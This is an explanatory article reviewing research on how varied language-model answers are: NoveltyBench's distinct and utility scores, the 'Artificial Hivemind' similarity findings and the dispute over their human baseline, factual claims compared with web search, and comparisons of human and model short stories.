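A model could reach a high distinct_k by writing nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues added a second score that takes quality into account. It imagines a user who reads answers one after another. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, called patience, and otherwise stops. An answer is worth something only if it belongs to a class that the user has not seen:

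utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · n_i · u_i

The sum runs over the k answers. n_i is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 if it belongs to an earlier one. u_i is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, scored by a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The fraction in front scales the result so that k different answers of quality 10 score 10. If patience is zero, the formula reduces to the quality of the first answer, which is what most benchmarks measure.

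NoveltyBench sets p at 0.8. With ten answers, the first carries 22% of the weight, the second 18% and the tenth 3%. A model that gives ten equivalent answers of perfect quality scores only 2.24 out of 10.

The order of the answers also affects utility. Tao came second among GPT-4o's five Fields Medal answers. If each answer had a quality of 8, the utility would be 4.3. With Tao last, it would be 3.4, because fewer users would read that far. Five different winners would score 8.

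### Results for 20 models

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 post-trained models in early 2025, drawing ten independent answers to each of the 1,100 prompts at a temperature of 1. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | distinct_10 | utility_10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
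| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest distinct score, an average of 1.76 classes per prompt. All ten of its answers must have fallen into one class on at least 24% of prompts, because every other prompt scores at least 2.

Larger models in a family tended to vary less, but size is at best a rough guide to variety. Google's Gemma 2 fits the pattern, with scores of 5.66, 3.25 and 3.03 for 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The Llama family fits it loosely, since the 405B model varied more than the 70B, and the 8B slightly more than the 3B (5.24 against 5.10). The Llama models came from three different releases, so their training differed as well as their size. GPT-4o also varied more than the smaller GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65), and Cohere's Command R+ varied more than the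 smaller Command R.

The second score, utility, is needed because a count of different answers ignores their quality. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many different answers as GPT-4o, but they were worse, so its utility was lower. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility because its answers were both varied and reasonably good. Among the open models, the larger ones did better when only the first answer counted, but they lost their lead as users were assumed to be more patient.

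Two sets of distinct scores are in circulation. The public NoveltyBench leaderboard scores each of the 20 models exactly 1.00 higher than the current version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues does. GPT-4o mini, for example, has 3.65 on the leaderboard and 2.65 in the paper. An independent run by the UK AI Security Institute supports the lower scores. In December 2025 the institute ran GPT-4o mini on its own version of the test and got a distinct score of 2.62. The model's utility was 3.55, against 3.11 in the paper, because the institute used a smaller reward model. That difference is larger than the gap in utility between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o (3.11 and 3.27), so small differences in utility mean little.

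These scores don't measure models against people, because they are based on ten model answers to each of the 1,100 prompts, while people gave eight answers to each of 100 prompts. They also don't show the effect of post-training, because the benchmark included no base models.

### Asking for another answer

For the comparison with people, Zhang and colleagues drew eight answers to each curated prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. They obtained the answers in four ways:

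- **Resampling:** the same prompt eight times, in separate conversations.
- **Paraphrasing:** a differently worded version of the prompt each time.
- **System prompt:** a standing instruction to act as "a producer of unique answers".
- **In-context regeneration:** one conversation, in which the researchers asked for a different answer each time and the model could see all its earlier ones.

Paraphrases and the instruction to be unique helped only slightly. In a fresh conversation, a model has no access to its answers to other users, so it may give the same "unique" answer every time. In-context regeneration worked far better. With it, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the people on utility.

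This is good evidence that the models could still produce other acceptable answers. NoveltyBench nevertheless concludes that the variety is not built into the models' output distributions and that users must deliberately elicit it. Resampling draws each answer from p(y | x), the probability of answer y to prompt x. Regeneration draws the second answer from p(y₂ | x, y₁), where y₁ is the first answer, and the request for something different makes a repeat unlikely. A model can therefore name eight different winners in a row even if its first distribution is very narrow.

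A model could reach the human level in this test without varying between users. If it always named Mirzakhani first, Tao second and James Maynard third, and continued in a fixed order, it would score 8 out of 8 in every conversation, but everyone who asked once would get "Mirzakhani". The eight people answer separately, without seeing what the others wrote, so the matching scores compare variety within one conversation with variety across a group. The same pattern appeared when models gave ten random numbers in one reply.

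Whether this matters depends on the use. A user who wants ideas for a horse's name can keep asking. Asking again doesn't help when a million users each ask once and take the first answer. It also costs more for a developer who needs many independent answers, because each request has to include the previous answers.

### Were the eight people a fair comparison?

The eight people were the paper's authors, who treat the variety in their answers as an approximate lower bound on human variety. This is reasonable for opinions and tastes, because a broader group would include people of other ages, incomes and countries, who would probably recommend a wider range of cars.

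But this group might also vary more than the public. They were building a test of variety and presumably knew what their answers were for, which may have encouraged unusual choices, such as "Oolong" and "Greg" as names for a mountain filly. They also had specialist knowledge. Eight researchers at a technical university could name seven Fields Medal winners, but many people could not name one, and those who could might mostly know the same few. Not all the human answers were good, since one person recommended a 2025 Rivian R1S for 2023.

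So the eight people could be more or less diverse than people in general, depending on the prompt. It is hard to doubt that people vary more than GPT-4o on a question like the one about cars, where the model gave the same answer in five of eight samples and the eight people gave eight different answers. The average size of the gap across prompts is much less certain.

Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether a model should vary like a group or stay consistent like one person. They note that medical or legal advice needs consistency, but that a consistent model can impose a single view on its users.

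### Scores for later models

The leaderboard lists only the original 20 models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects results from several creativity benchmarks. Its table includes NoveltyBench scores for older models but none for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most later scores come from researchers testing ways to increase variety, who often changed the procedure.

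*Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a distinct score of 3.09 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from 2025. That score is within the range of the larger models in the original test. The paper's method picks three random nouns before each answer, searches the web for them and gives the model a map of connections between the results and the question. This raised Qwen's score to 4.48 and GPT-4o mini's from 2.65 to 3.41, though much of the added randomness came from outside the model.

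The highest score among the models tested without this method was 7.35, from a version of Llama 3.1 that Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues trained for creativity (*Creative Preference Optimization*, 2025). The method raised that score only to 7.67. The researchers used human answers to creativity tests and gave extra weight in preference training to unusual or surprising answers. So post-training need not produce a narrow model if it also rewards variety.

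Misaki and Akiba ran the curated prompts on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with eight separate answers to each. Even their baseline prompt asked for a diverse answer, so these scores are not the model's default:

| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
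| Random string first | 6.19 | 5.92 |

With the random string, DeepSeek-R1 usually listed candidate answers and used the string to pick one. For creative writing, it more often made a template and used parts of the string to fill in the details. On the WildChat prompts, where answers are harder to vary, the method raised the score from 3.39 to 5.25. This result is better evidence than in-context regeneration of whether a model can vary its answers between users, because the model wrote each answer in a separate conversation without seeing the others.

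Liu and colleagues tested the most recent models on 200 of the WildChat prompts. They told each model to list all the answers it could think of and repeated the request until they had 50 answers. They then used NoveltyBench's classifier to count the distinct answers.

| Model | Different answers out of 50 | Answers per list | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
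| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 |

These counts have no human baseline, and they cannot be compared with distinct_10 because the procedures differ. Within the table, the 2026 models gave better answers than GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, but their answers were no more varied.

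The lists also give some idea of how closely real models follow the fixed order described above. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed about seven lists to reach 50 answers, and 24 of those answers were distinct. Identical lists with no internal repeats would have produced about seven distinct answers, and lists with nothing in common would have produced 50. The lists therefore overlapped heavily without being identical.

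Asking for lists lowered the quality of the answers. Across the 18 open models, a randomly chosen model gave 13.7 different answers out of 50 when asked for one answer at a time and 27.8 when asked for lists, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Later items in a list tended to be worse. The way of asking also changed which models looked varied. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest distinct score of the original 20 models when each answer came from a separate conversation, but it gave fewer different answers than GPT-5.4 when it wrote lists.

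## The "Artificial Hivemind" study and the dispute over its baseline

NoveltyBench has human answers to 100 short prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models and uses real requests from users, but it has no human answers. It reported that language models repeat themselves and that different models give very similar answers. In September 2026, researchers at Stanford University reanalysed the evidence and argued that much of this similarity arises because the models are answering the same question.

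### What Jiang and colleagues measured

Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that NoveltyBench also used. They used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 that allow many good answers, and called the resulting dataset Infinity-Chat. About 58% of its requests ask for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming, though one request can belong to several categories.

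For the main test, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 100 requests from more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. This top-p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They describe these settings as highly random, but the cut-off removes the least likely tokens at every step, which reduces variety somewhat.

The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar a model's answers to the same request were, averaging over all pairs of answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for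 a self-help page, which is less surprising because Alibaba made both.

The study collected 31,250 human judgements, but only of answers written by models. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and compared each of ten pairs. When people rated several answers about equally, the scores of reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less well. This suggests one way post-training could narrow a model's output. A reward model may favour one of two equally good answers, and preference training then makes the other rare. However, Jiang and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show how much of the similarity post-training caused.

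### One river and many smaller metaphors

The best-known example in the study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models and reported "just two primary clusters". The metaphor was a river in the larger cluster and a weaver in the smaller one.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this description. They collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, and Jiang and colleagues shared 2,150 of their own answers, from 43 models.

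The plot shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, which account for about 18% of the variation in the 2,150 original answers. Answers that overlap on the plot can therefore be far apart in other directions. Even without the plot, the number of clusters depends on the method and its settings. On the original answers, one method found 42 clusters, another five and a third four, and two of these methods found exactly two clusters at coarse settings.

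Reading the answers is a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 list everything each answer compared time to. Some answers contain several comparisons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Next most common | Sculptor, 18.4% | Thief, 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Different comparisons in total | 37 | 144 |
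| River, among answers with one comparison | 85.1% | 92.0% |

As a check, another copy of Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers from each set without seeing the labels. For all 100 of the new answers and 96 of the original ones, the main comparison it identified was among those already listed for that answer. Two copies of one model can make the same mistakes, but a metaphor like "time is a river" is hard to misread.

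One metaphor is therefore dominant, many others are rare, and the weaver is not even the second most common. This correction makes the models' answers look more concentrated. Two equally common metaphors would have a collision probability of 0.5, while the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor have one of about 0.73, or an effective number of 1.4. Schaeffer and colleagues report an effective number of 1.86 for the same answers because their entropy-based formula gives rare answers more weight.

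The tail matters for anyone trying to get more variety, because it means that asking again can produce a metaphor other than a river or a weaver. Someone who drew ten single-metaphor answers from the new set would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one without a river. That figure is for the 15 models together, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has a tail of its own.

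Much of the tail comes from answers that list several metaphors instead of choosing one. Of the 750 new answers, 132 did this. Three Gemini models wrote 125 of them, and the five OpenAI models wrote none. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in these lists. These models offered variety within a reply instead of between replies, as the Llama 2 assistant did on contested questions. Even so, 79 of the 132 lists included a river.

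Time also draws unusually repetitive metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 11 other topics they had chosen in advance, and Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers on each topic by main idea. The table shows four of the 12 topics. The average similarity is one minus the average distance that Schaeffer and colleagues report for all 750 answers.

| Topic | Average similarity | Share of most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
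|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.70 | 68% | 1.63 |
| Hope | 0.68 | 24% | 4.42 |
| Travel | 0.65 | 42% | 2.95 |
| Nature | 0.60 | 23% | 4.90 |

Answers about time and hope were almost equally similar on average, but most answers about time shared one idea, while the answers about hope did not. An average similarity of about 0.7 can therefore mean either that the models repeat one idea or that they express several ideas in similar language.

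### How similar should two answers be?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement and found a median of 0.11. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than such a pair, whether people or models wrote them, because they share a topic and usually a format.

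Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified different ideas both by clustering the embeddings of the original answers to 50 requests and by having Claude Fable 5 read and sort 100 answers to each of 15 requests.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
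| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request and model, from Jiang and colleagues | – | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is thus quite common even between answers with different ideas. Similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that does not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

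Some of the original effect remains. Pairs of answers to the same request exceed 0.8 in similarity about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters, and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels. The labels are better evidence than the clusters because the clusters come from the same embeddings as the similarity scores. Also, for 34 of the 50 requests, a fallback method split the answers into exactly five groups regardless of how many ideas they contained, so some pairs from different clusters may share an idea.

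Both ratios are still rough. The 61.2% comes from repeated answers by one model, which tend to be more alike than answers from different models, while the pairs with different ideas come from a mixture of models. Jiang and colleagues also call the 61.2% a share of pairs, but they take it from a chart that appears to group requests by the average similarity of their answers. It would then be a share of requests, which is not directly comparable with a share of pairs.

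The stricter comparison can overstate or understate the effect. It describes a group in which nobody repeats anyone else's idea, but real people do, so a human group would exceed it too. All the answers also came from models, and if models share a style when writing about a given topic, that style raises the similarity between their different ideas and hides part of the effect. Style has almost no influence when the topics differ, since answers to different requests have a median similarity of 0.111 within one model and 0.109 across models. Its influence within a topic is unknown.

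Another of the study's measurements has a similar problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and found that about eight of the 25 models had written them. If every model gave its own distinct kind of answer, one model would have written all 50. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, in which the 50 answers are chosen at random. Each model wrote 4% of the answers, so the chance that a given model is missing from the 50 is about 0.96⁵⁰, or 0.13, and the set would contain about 22 models. The observed figure of eight is between these extremes, and nobody has calculated how many of 25 varied writers would appear in the 50 most similar answers.

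### Why human answers would decide the matter

The ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus compared the world to a river, and people have long described time as flowing. Models that describe time as a river may have lost diversity, or they may be reproducing a human habit.

The collision ratio, R, depends heavily on the missing human data. If people chose metaphors in the same proportions as the models, R would be 1. If 30% of people wrote about a river and everyone else chose a metaphor that nobody else used, the human collision probability would be about 0.09 and R would be about 8. The model answers are compatible with both cases.

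Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small online pilot with three prompts. They suspected that models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the data as a baseline. Including model-written answers would make people look more like models and hide a real difference. They recommend using attention checks and verifying where each answer came from. Answers written before chatbots were widely available would avoid the problem, but they exist only for prompts that someone had already asked.

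*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* partly does this with existing data. It uses 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations. Most prompts have about three human answers. The researchers drew 50 answers to each prompt from 23 open models. They used the same temperature, top-p setting and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
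|---|---|
| One model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The gap between one sampled model and the human group is 0.200. It falls to 0.093 when two models are compared with two people. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often gave incoherent answers in languages other than English.

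Answer length does not seem to explain the gap. The models wrote about four times as much as the people (2,337 characters against 585), but cutting every answer to 500 characters only narrowed the gap between one model and the human group from 0.143 to 0.134, measured with a second embedding model. The correction is imperfect because it compares the openings of most model answers with human answers that are mostly complete. The gap also appeared in a measure of shared four-character sequences, which uses no embeddings.

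Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, one of the languages into which the models translated worst. The better a model translated into a language, the more its own answers in that language resembled one another, relative to people's answers. This relationship held after the researchers removed cases in which models often answered in the wrong language, so it is not due only to weak models writing nonsense.

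These results support the claim that models are more alike than people. They also suggest that a shared model style accounts for part of the similarity between model answers that express different ideas. Pairs of human answers had an average similarity of 0.66, while pairs of model answers with different ideas had medians of 0.70 to 0.72. This comparison is only a hint, because the prompts and languages differed. Nobody sorted the human answers by idea, so it is still unknown how often people repeat one another's ideas, or how many would choose the river.

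### Changing the sampling or the prompt

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a different sampling method would restore variety. Min-p sampling discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, in this case a tenth. More tokens therefore remain when the probabilities are spread out than when one token dominates. With min-p and a temperature of 2, 61.2% of scores were above 0.8, compared with 79% under ordinary sampling, though the two figures may not count the same thing. They concluded that developers need to preserve variety during training so that users don't have to find the right settings themselves.

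Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method cannot represent every approach that avoids retraining. Jiang and colleagues did not test any change to training either, so their study offers no evidence that training would work better. Min-p was also a weak choice for the test. Schaeffer had earlier led a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. Any fall in similarity in Jiang and colleagues' test may have come from the higher temperature.

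As a counterexample, Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the prompt in five ways and tried each version on 12 topics and 15 models. One version added the word "creative". Another told the model to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. The most effective version told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. It raised the average distance between all answers from 0.34 to 0.44, and the effective rank, which counts the independent directions in which answers vary, from 44 to 120. These answers were about a quarter shorter than the originals, so length cannot explain the gain.

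All five versions increased the variety within each model's answers but did less to separate the models from one another. Four of the five brought the models' average answers slightly closer together in direction, although the remaining differences were spread over more dimensions.

It is less clear that the new prompts produced more ideas. Claude Fable 5 sorted answers to the original prompt and two of the new ones:

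| Prompt | Most common idea, among classified answers | Effective number of ideas | Answers it could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 3.34 | 20% |
| Poet, or avoiding the usual metaphor | 34–35% | 3.97–3.99 | 39–45% |

A smaller share of answers used the most common idea, but the increase in the number of ideas could easily have been due to chance. The method could also have missed an increase, because it counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it. Ten new metaphors that appeared twice each would not have been counted. The unclassified answers might contain many new ideas or merely odd ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality.

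NoveltyBench had also found that telling a model to be unique helped only slightly, while asking for another answer in the same conversation helped much more. The rewordings show that developers could change the spread of answers without retraining, for example by adding an instruction to every request, but not that this kind of instruction restores the variety of a human group.

Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged some of these limits in their paper. They wrote that the contrast between the river and weaver metaphors may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some variety in answers. They also planned to test other sampling methods and training that rewards variety. They did not list the lack of human answers as a limitation.

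### Factual claims compared with web search

Jiang and colleagues measured models at one point in time, so their results don't show whether newer models are becoming more diverse. There is little sign of this on metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them newer, and answers from the same model still had an average similarity of 0.805.

Factual writing gives a different picture. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They worked in four steps:

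1. They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to every model.
2. Llama 3.1 70B broke the answers down into separate claims, about 70 million in all.
3. A smaller model grouped claims that implied each other, so that paraphrases counted as one.
4. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims per topic, using the same entropy formula as Schaeffer and colleagues.

Before the last step, they adjusted for how completely each sample covered the claims a model would make. Otherwise a varied model would score too low, because many of its rare claims would be missing from the sample.

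The number of effective claims rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Wright and colleagues present this as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Jiang and colleagues, that models' lack of diversity is static. The two findings are compatible, because a newer model can state more facts when requests vary and still give nearly the same metaphor whenever someone repeats one request.

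Every model's output was less varied than the web search baseline. That baseline, the text of up to 40 pages that Google returned for each topic, averaged 3,110 effective claims. GPT-5, the best model, reached 2,621, so search was about 19% more varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not fully adjust the search results for claims they had not yet seen. A typical model produced about 940 effective claims from memory and 1,600 when it could use retrieved web pages.

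Like the human baselines, this baseline compares one model with many authors. It also counts both true and false claims. Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones, but some of that variety may be mistakes. Wright and colleagues suggest instead that larger models memorize more and so repeat the same material, but they did not test either explanation.

Retrieved pages helped most on topics with varied search results: the average gain for a country's topics correlated at 0.73 with the diversity of the search results about them. Wright and colleagues had searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. They also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries they examined, the models covered significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local ones,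 and the other three showed no significant difference. All the requests were in English, so the models might draw more on local sources when asked in the local language.

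## Short stories by people and by models

The dispute over metaphors lacked human answers, but many human answers to story prompts already exist. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post a premise and others reply with stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) used the forum to compare people's stories with those of ten models.

Thennal and Hatzel chose 44 prompts and two human stories for each. Every human story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two writers had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither had much chance to read the other's story and avoid its plot. Each model also wrote two stories per prompt. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, three open models of about 30 billion parameters, and three versions of a smaller Olmo 3 model, one from each stage of post-training.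 Thennal and Hatzel left out the Olmo 3 base model because its stories were incoherent, so they could not measure the full effect of post-training.

### Which of two stories is closer?

People find it hard to rate the similarity of two stories on a scale, so Thennal and Hatzel showed raters three stories written for the same prompt, one of them the reference, and asked which of the other two was more similar to it. They instructed the raters to compare themes, events and outcomes, and to ignore style, names and setting.

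Suppose the reference is one of Claude's two stories, and the candidates are Claude's other story and one by GPT-5.2. If Claude's stories are no more similar to each other than to GPT-5.2's, Claude's other story should be the closer match about half the time. A model's self-similarity is the share of such comparisons, against all rivals, in which its own story is the closer match.

Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 of these triplets, one person from each country per triplet, and agreed on 86% of them.

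| Reference | Candidates | Triplets | Judged closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human, model | 11 | Model, 72.7% |
| Model | Human, same model | 7 | Same model, 100% |
| Model | Human, different model | 28 | Different model, 91.1% |
| Model | Same model, different model | 18 | Same model, 88.9% |

The 72.7% in the first row is 8 of 11 triplets. A fair coin would give at least 8 heads in 11 tosses about 11% of the time, so this row is weak evidence by itself.

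For a larger comparison, GPT-5 summarized the theme, events and outcome of every story, and an embedding model measured which summaries were closest. This method agreed with the human judgements 82% of the time. Over 53,240 triplets, self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for almost all the larger models, with Kimi K2.5 lowest at 73.9%. For people it was 30.8%. The study treats all human authors as one source, so the second human story was always compared with a model's story. The model's story was closer to the first human story in 69.2% of cases. When the reference story came from a model, a human story was closer to it than another model's story was in only 9.2% to 16.8% of cases.

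The human figure is less certain than the number of triplets suggests, because its 880 comparisons reuse the same 44 pairs of human stories against ten models.

### Close to the human average?

Human self-similarity also depends on which models the human stories are compared with. In separate tests with GPT-5 as the judge, counting only its most confident verdicts, it was 6.8% against the four leading models, 21.6% against the mid-sized open models and 50.0% against the small Olmo 3 models. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that leading models converge on a "mean" story, which resembles individual human stories but lacks the differences between them. The small models also repeat themselves, but their stories are less like human stories.

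A little geometry shows how a model's story can be closer to a person's than another person's is. Treat each story as a point. Let σ_h² be the average squared distance of human stories from their centre, σ_m² the same for a model's stories, and d the distance between the two centres. For independent stories, the average squared distances are:

- between two human stories: 2σ_h²
- between a human story and a model story: σ_h² + σ_m² + d²

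The model story is closer on average whenever σ_m² + d² is less than σ_h². A model's stories can therefore be closer on average because they vary little, even if their centre differs from that of human stories.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, measured how much human and model stories varied and where each group was centred. They took 10,272 published short stories, had an AI model write a prompt that could have produced each one, and gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the five models, coded every story for 304 features, such as the number of subplots and the order of events. Human stories lay an average of 33.2 units from their centre, compared with 27.4 for the models' stories. The human centre was 6.6 units from a typical model's centre, while the models'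 centres were 4.3 units apart.

If these averages are treated as typical distances, the formulas give about 2,200 between two human stories and 1,900 between a human story and a model story. A human story would therefore usually be closer to a model story than to another human story, even though the centres differ. Model stories vary less than human stories and differ from them in consistent ways, so they are not just average human stories. For example, 79% of the model stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones, and narrators explained the theme in 77% of model stories and 52% of human ones. A classifier using features of this kind, with no information about style, separated human from model stories with an F1 score of 93.2%.

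Russell and colleagues had only one human story per prompt, so the spread they measured among human stories includes differences between prompts. They also chose the features by looking for differences between the sources, which makes it easier to find a separation between them.

The Reddit sample has its own limits. Readers may upvote surprising stories, so popular ones may vary more than typical ones, and a 250-word story has little room for subplots or a slow change of direction. Two stories per prompt are enough to show that a model repeats itself, but not to estimate how many plots it would produce in 50 attempts. The human stories date from 2014 to 2024, so chatbots may have written a few of the latest, which would make the gap between people and models look smaller than it is.

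### Attempts to get more varied stories

Thennal and Hatzel also had models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier model stories and was asked to make its own as different from them as possible. The models' self-similarity fell, but their stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories, and overall diversity improved little.

This test is demanding because triplets measure only relative closeness. Even if every model moved away from its usual plot, the judge would keep choosing the model's story as long as people's stories were further away. The result therefore does not contradict NoveltyBench, where a similar request raised the number of different short answers to the human level.

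Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowered the self-similarity of Olmo 3's SFT model from 99.2% to 76.9%, but barely changed it in the copies from the two later stages, which had also undergone preference training. Even at 1, the SFT model's stories were rarely closer to a human story than to another model's. The experiment measured how much variety low temperatures remove, but did not cover temperatures above 1.

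Reasoning had no consistent effect either. It raised Qwen3's self-similarity from 83.5% to 89.8% but slightly lowered an Olmo model's. Another way to increase diversity is further training. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) rewarded two small models for varying genre, style, tone and names, which raised diversity measures by more than 9% on average over other methods.

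### How much does the shared prompt explain?

Stories, like metaphors, are more alike when they are written from the same prompt. In the triplets, people and models had the same prompts, so the prompt alone cannot explain why the models' stories were more alike than the people's. It could still explain much of the similarity between different models' stories.

Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, tested this on 51,240 of the model stories from StoryScope. The study measured the distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, and compared it with the distance between one model's story for that prompt and the other model's stories for the three most similar prompts. Pairs with the same prompt were about 41% closer. The difference would be near zero if the models told one story regardless of the prompt, so much of their similarity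 depends on the particular prompt.

The difference shrank as the comparison prompts became more alike. It was 25% for the 690 prompts with a close match and 17% for the 383 with a very close match. Some decline is expected because closely matched prompts share more instructions, but these small groups may also differ from the rest in other ways.

The remaining similarity has two possible causes. The prompt may dictate the shared features, or the models may make the same choices where the prompt leaves details open. Distinguishing between these causes would require human stories written for the same prompts, which the audit doesn't include.

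The size of the effect also depends on who codes the stories. Sedaghat Payam recoded 14 features in 400 stories by reviewing labels that an AI system had suggested. On those stories, the difference was 19% with the new codes and 38% with the original ones. The two sets of codes agreed in 79.5% of stories on whether there was a single climax, but in only 28.5% on how much initiative the protagonist takes. This is also a reason to be cautious about Russell and colleagues' distances, although they report good agreement between their coding model and people.

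Thennal and Hatzel also tested sets of three stories that each answered a different prompt. When the reference story was by a model, GPT-5 judged a human story closer to it than the other model-written story up to 31.9% of the time, compared with at most 3.9% when all three shared a prompt. Some of the increase occurs because unrelated prompts make the judgement noisier. The rest suggests that models are especially alike in how they develop a given premise.

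### Plots and sentences that recur

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a lost man asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's reply and sampled 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 he told him to take the second right. Sixteen of the continuations mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

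Xu and colleagues measured such repetition by splitting 100 human stories and TV plot summaries, and model stories written from the same openings, into short passages. For each passage, they cut the story off at several earlier points, had a model write 20 continuations from each point and asked GPT-4 how many contained a similar event. The score is a weighted average of −log p, where p is the share of continuations that contain a similar event. A passage scores 3.0 if one in 20 continuations from every point contains a similar event, and 13.8 if none do. The score therefore depends mostly on how many events the model never produces.

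Human stories scored over 6 points higher than Llama 3's. Some gap would appear even if people were just as repetitive, because a model will predict its own plots better than a person's. But when GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on TV plots and 1.6 on Reddit prompts, so the two models shared most of their plot ideas. The study did not include continuations of each story by 20 people, which would have shown how often people repeat one another.

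GPT-4 could still produce rarer plots. Xu and colleagues built one story by drawing 100 options for each passage and keeping the most unusual. The story's score rose by 5.3 points to the human level, but this took about 2,000 times as many model calls. When they scored the story against 100 continuations instead of 20, it fell 6.4 points short of the human story.

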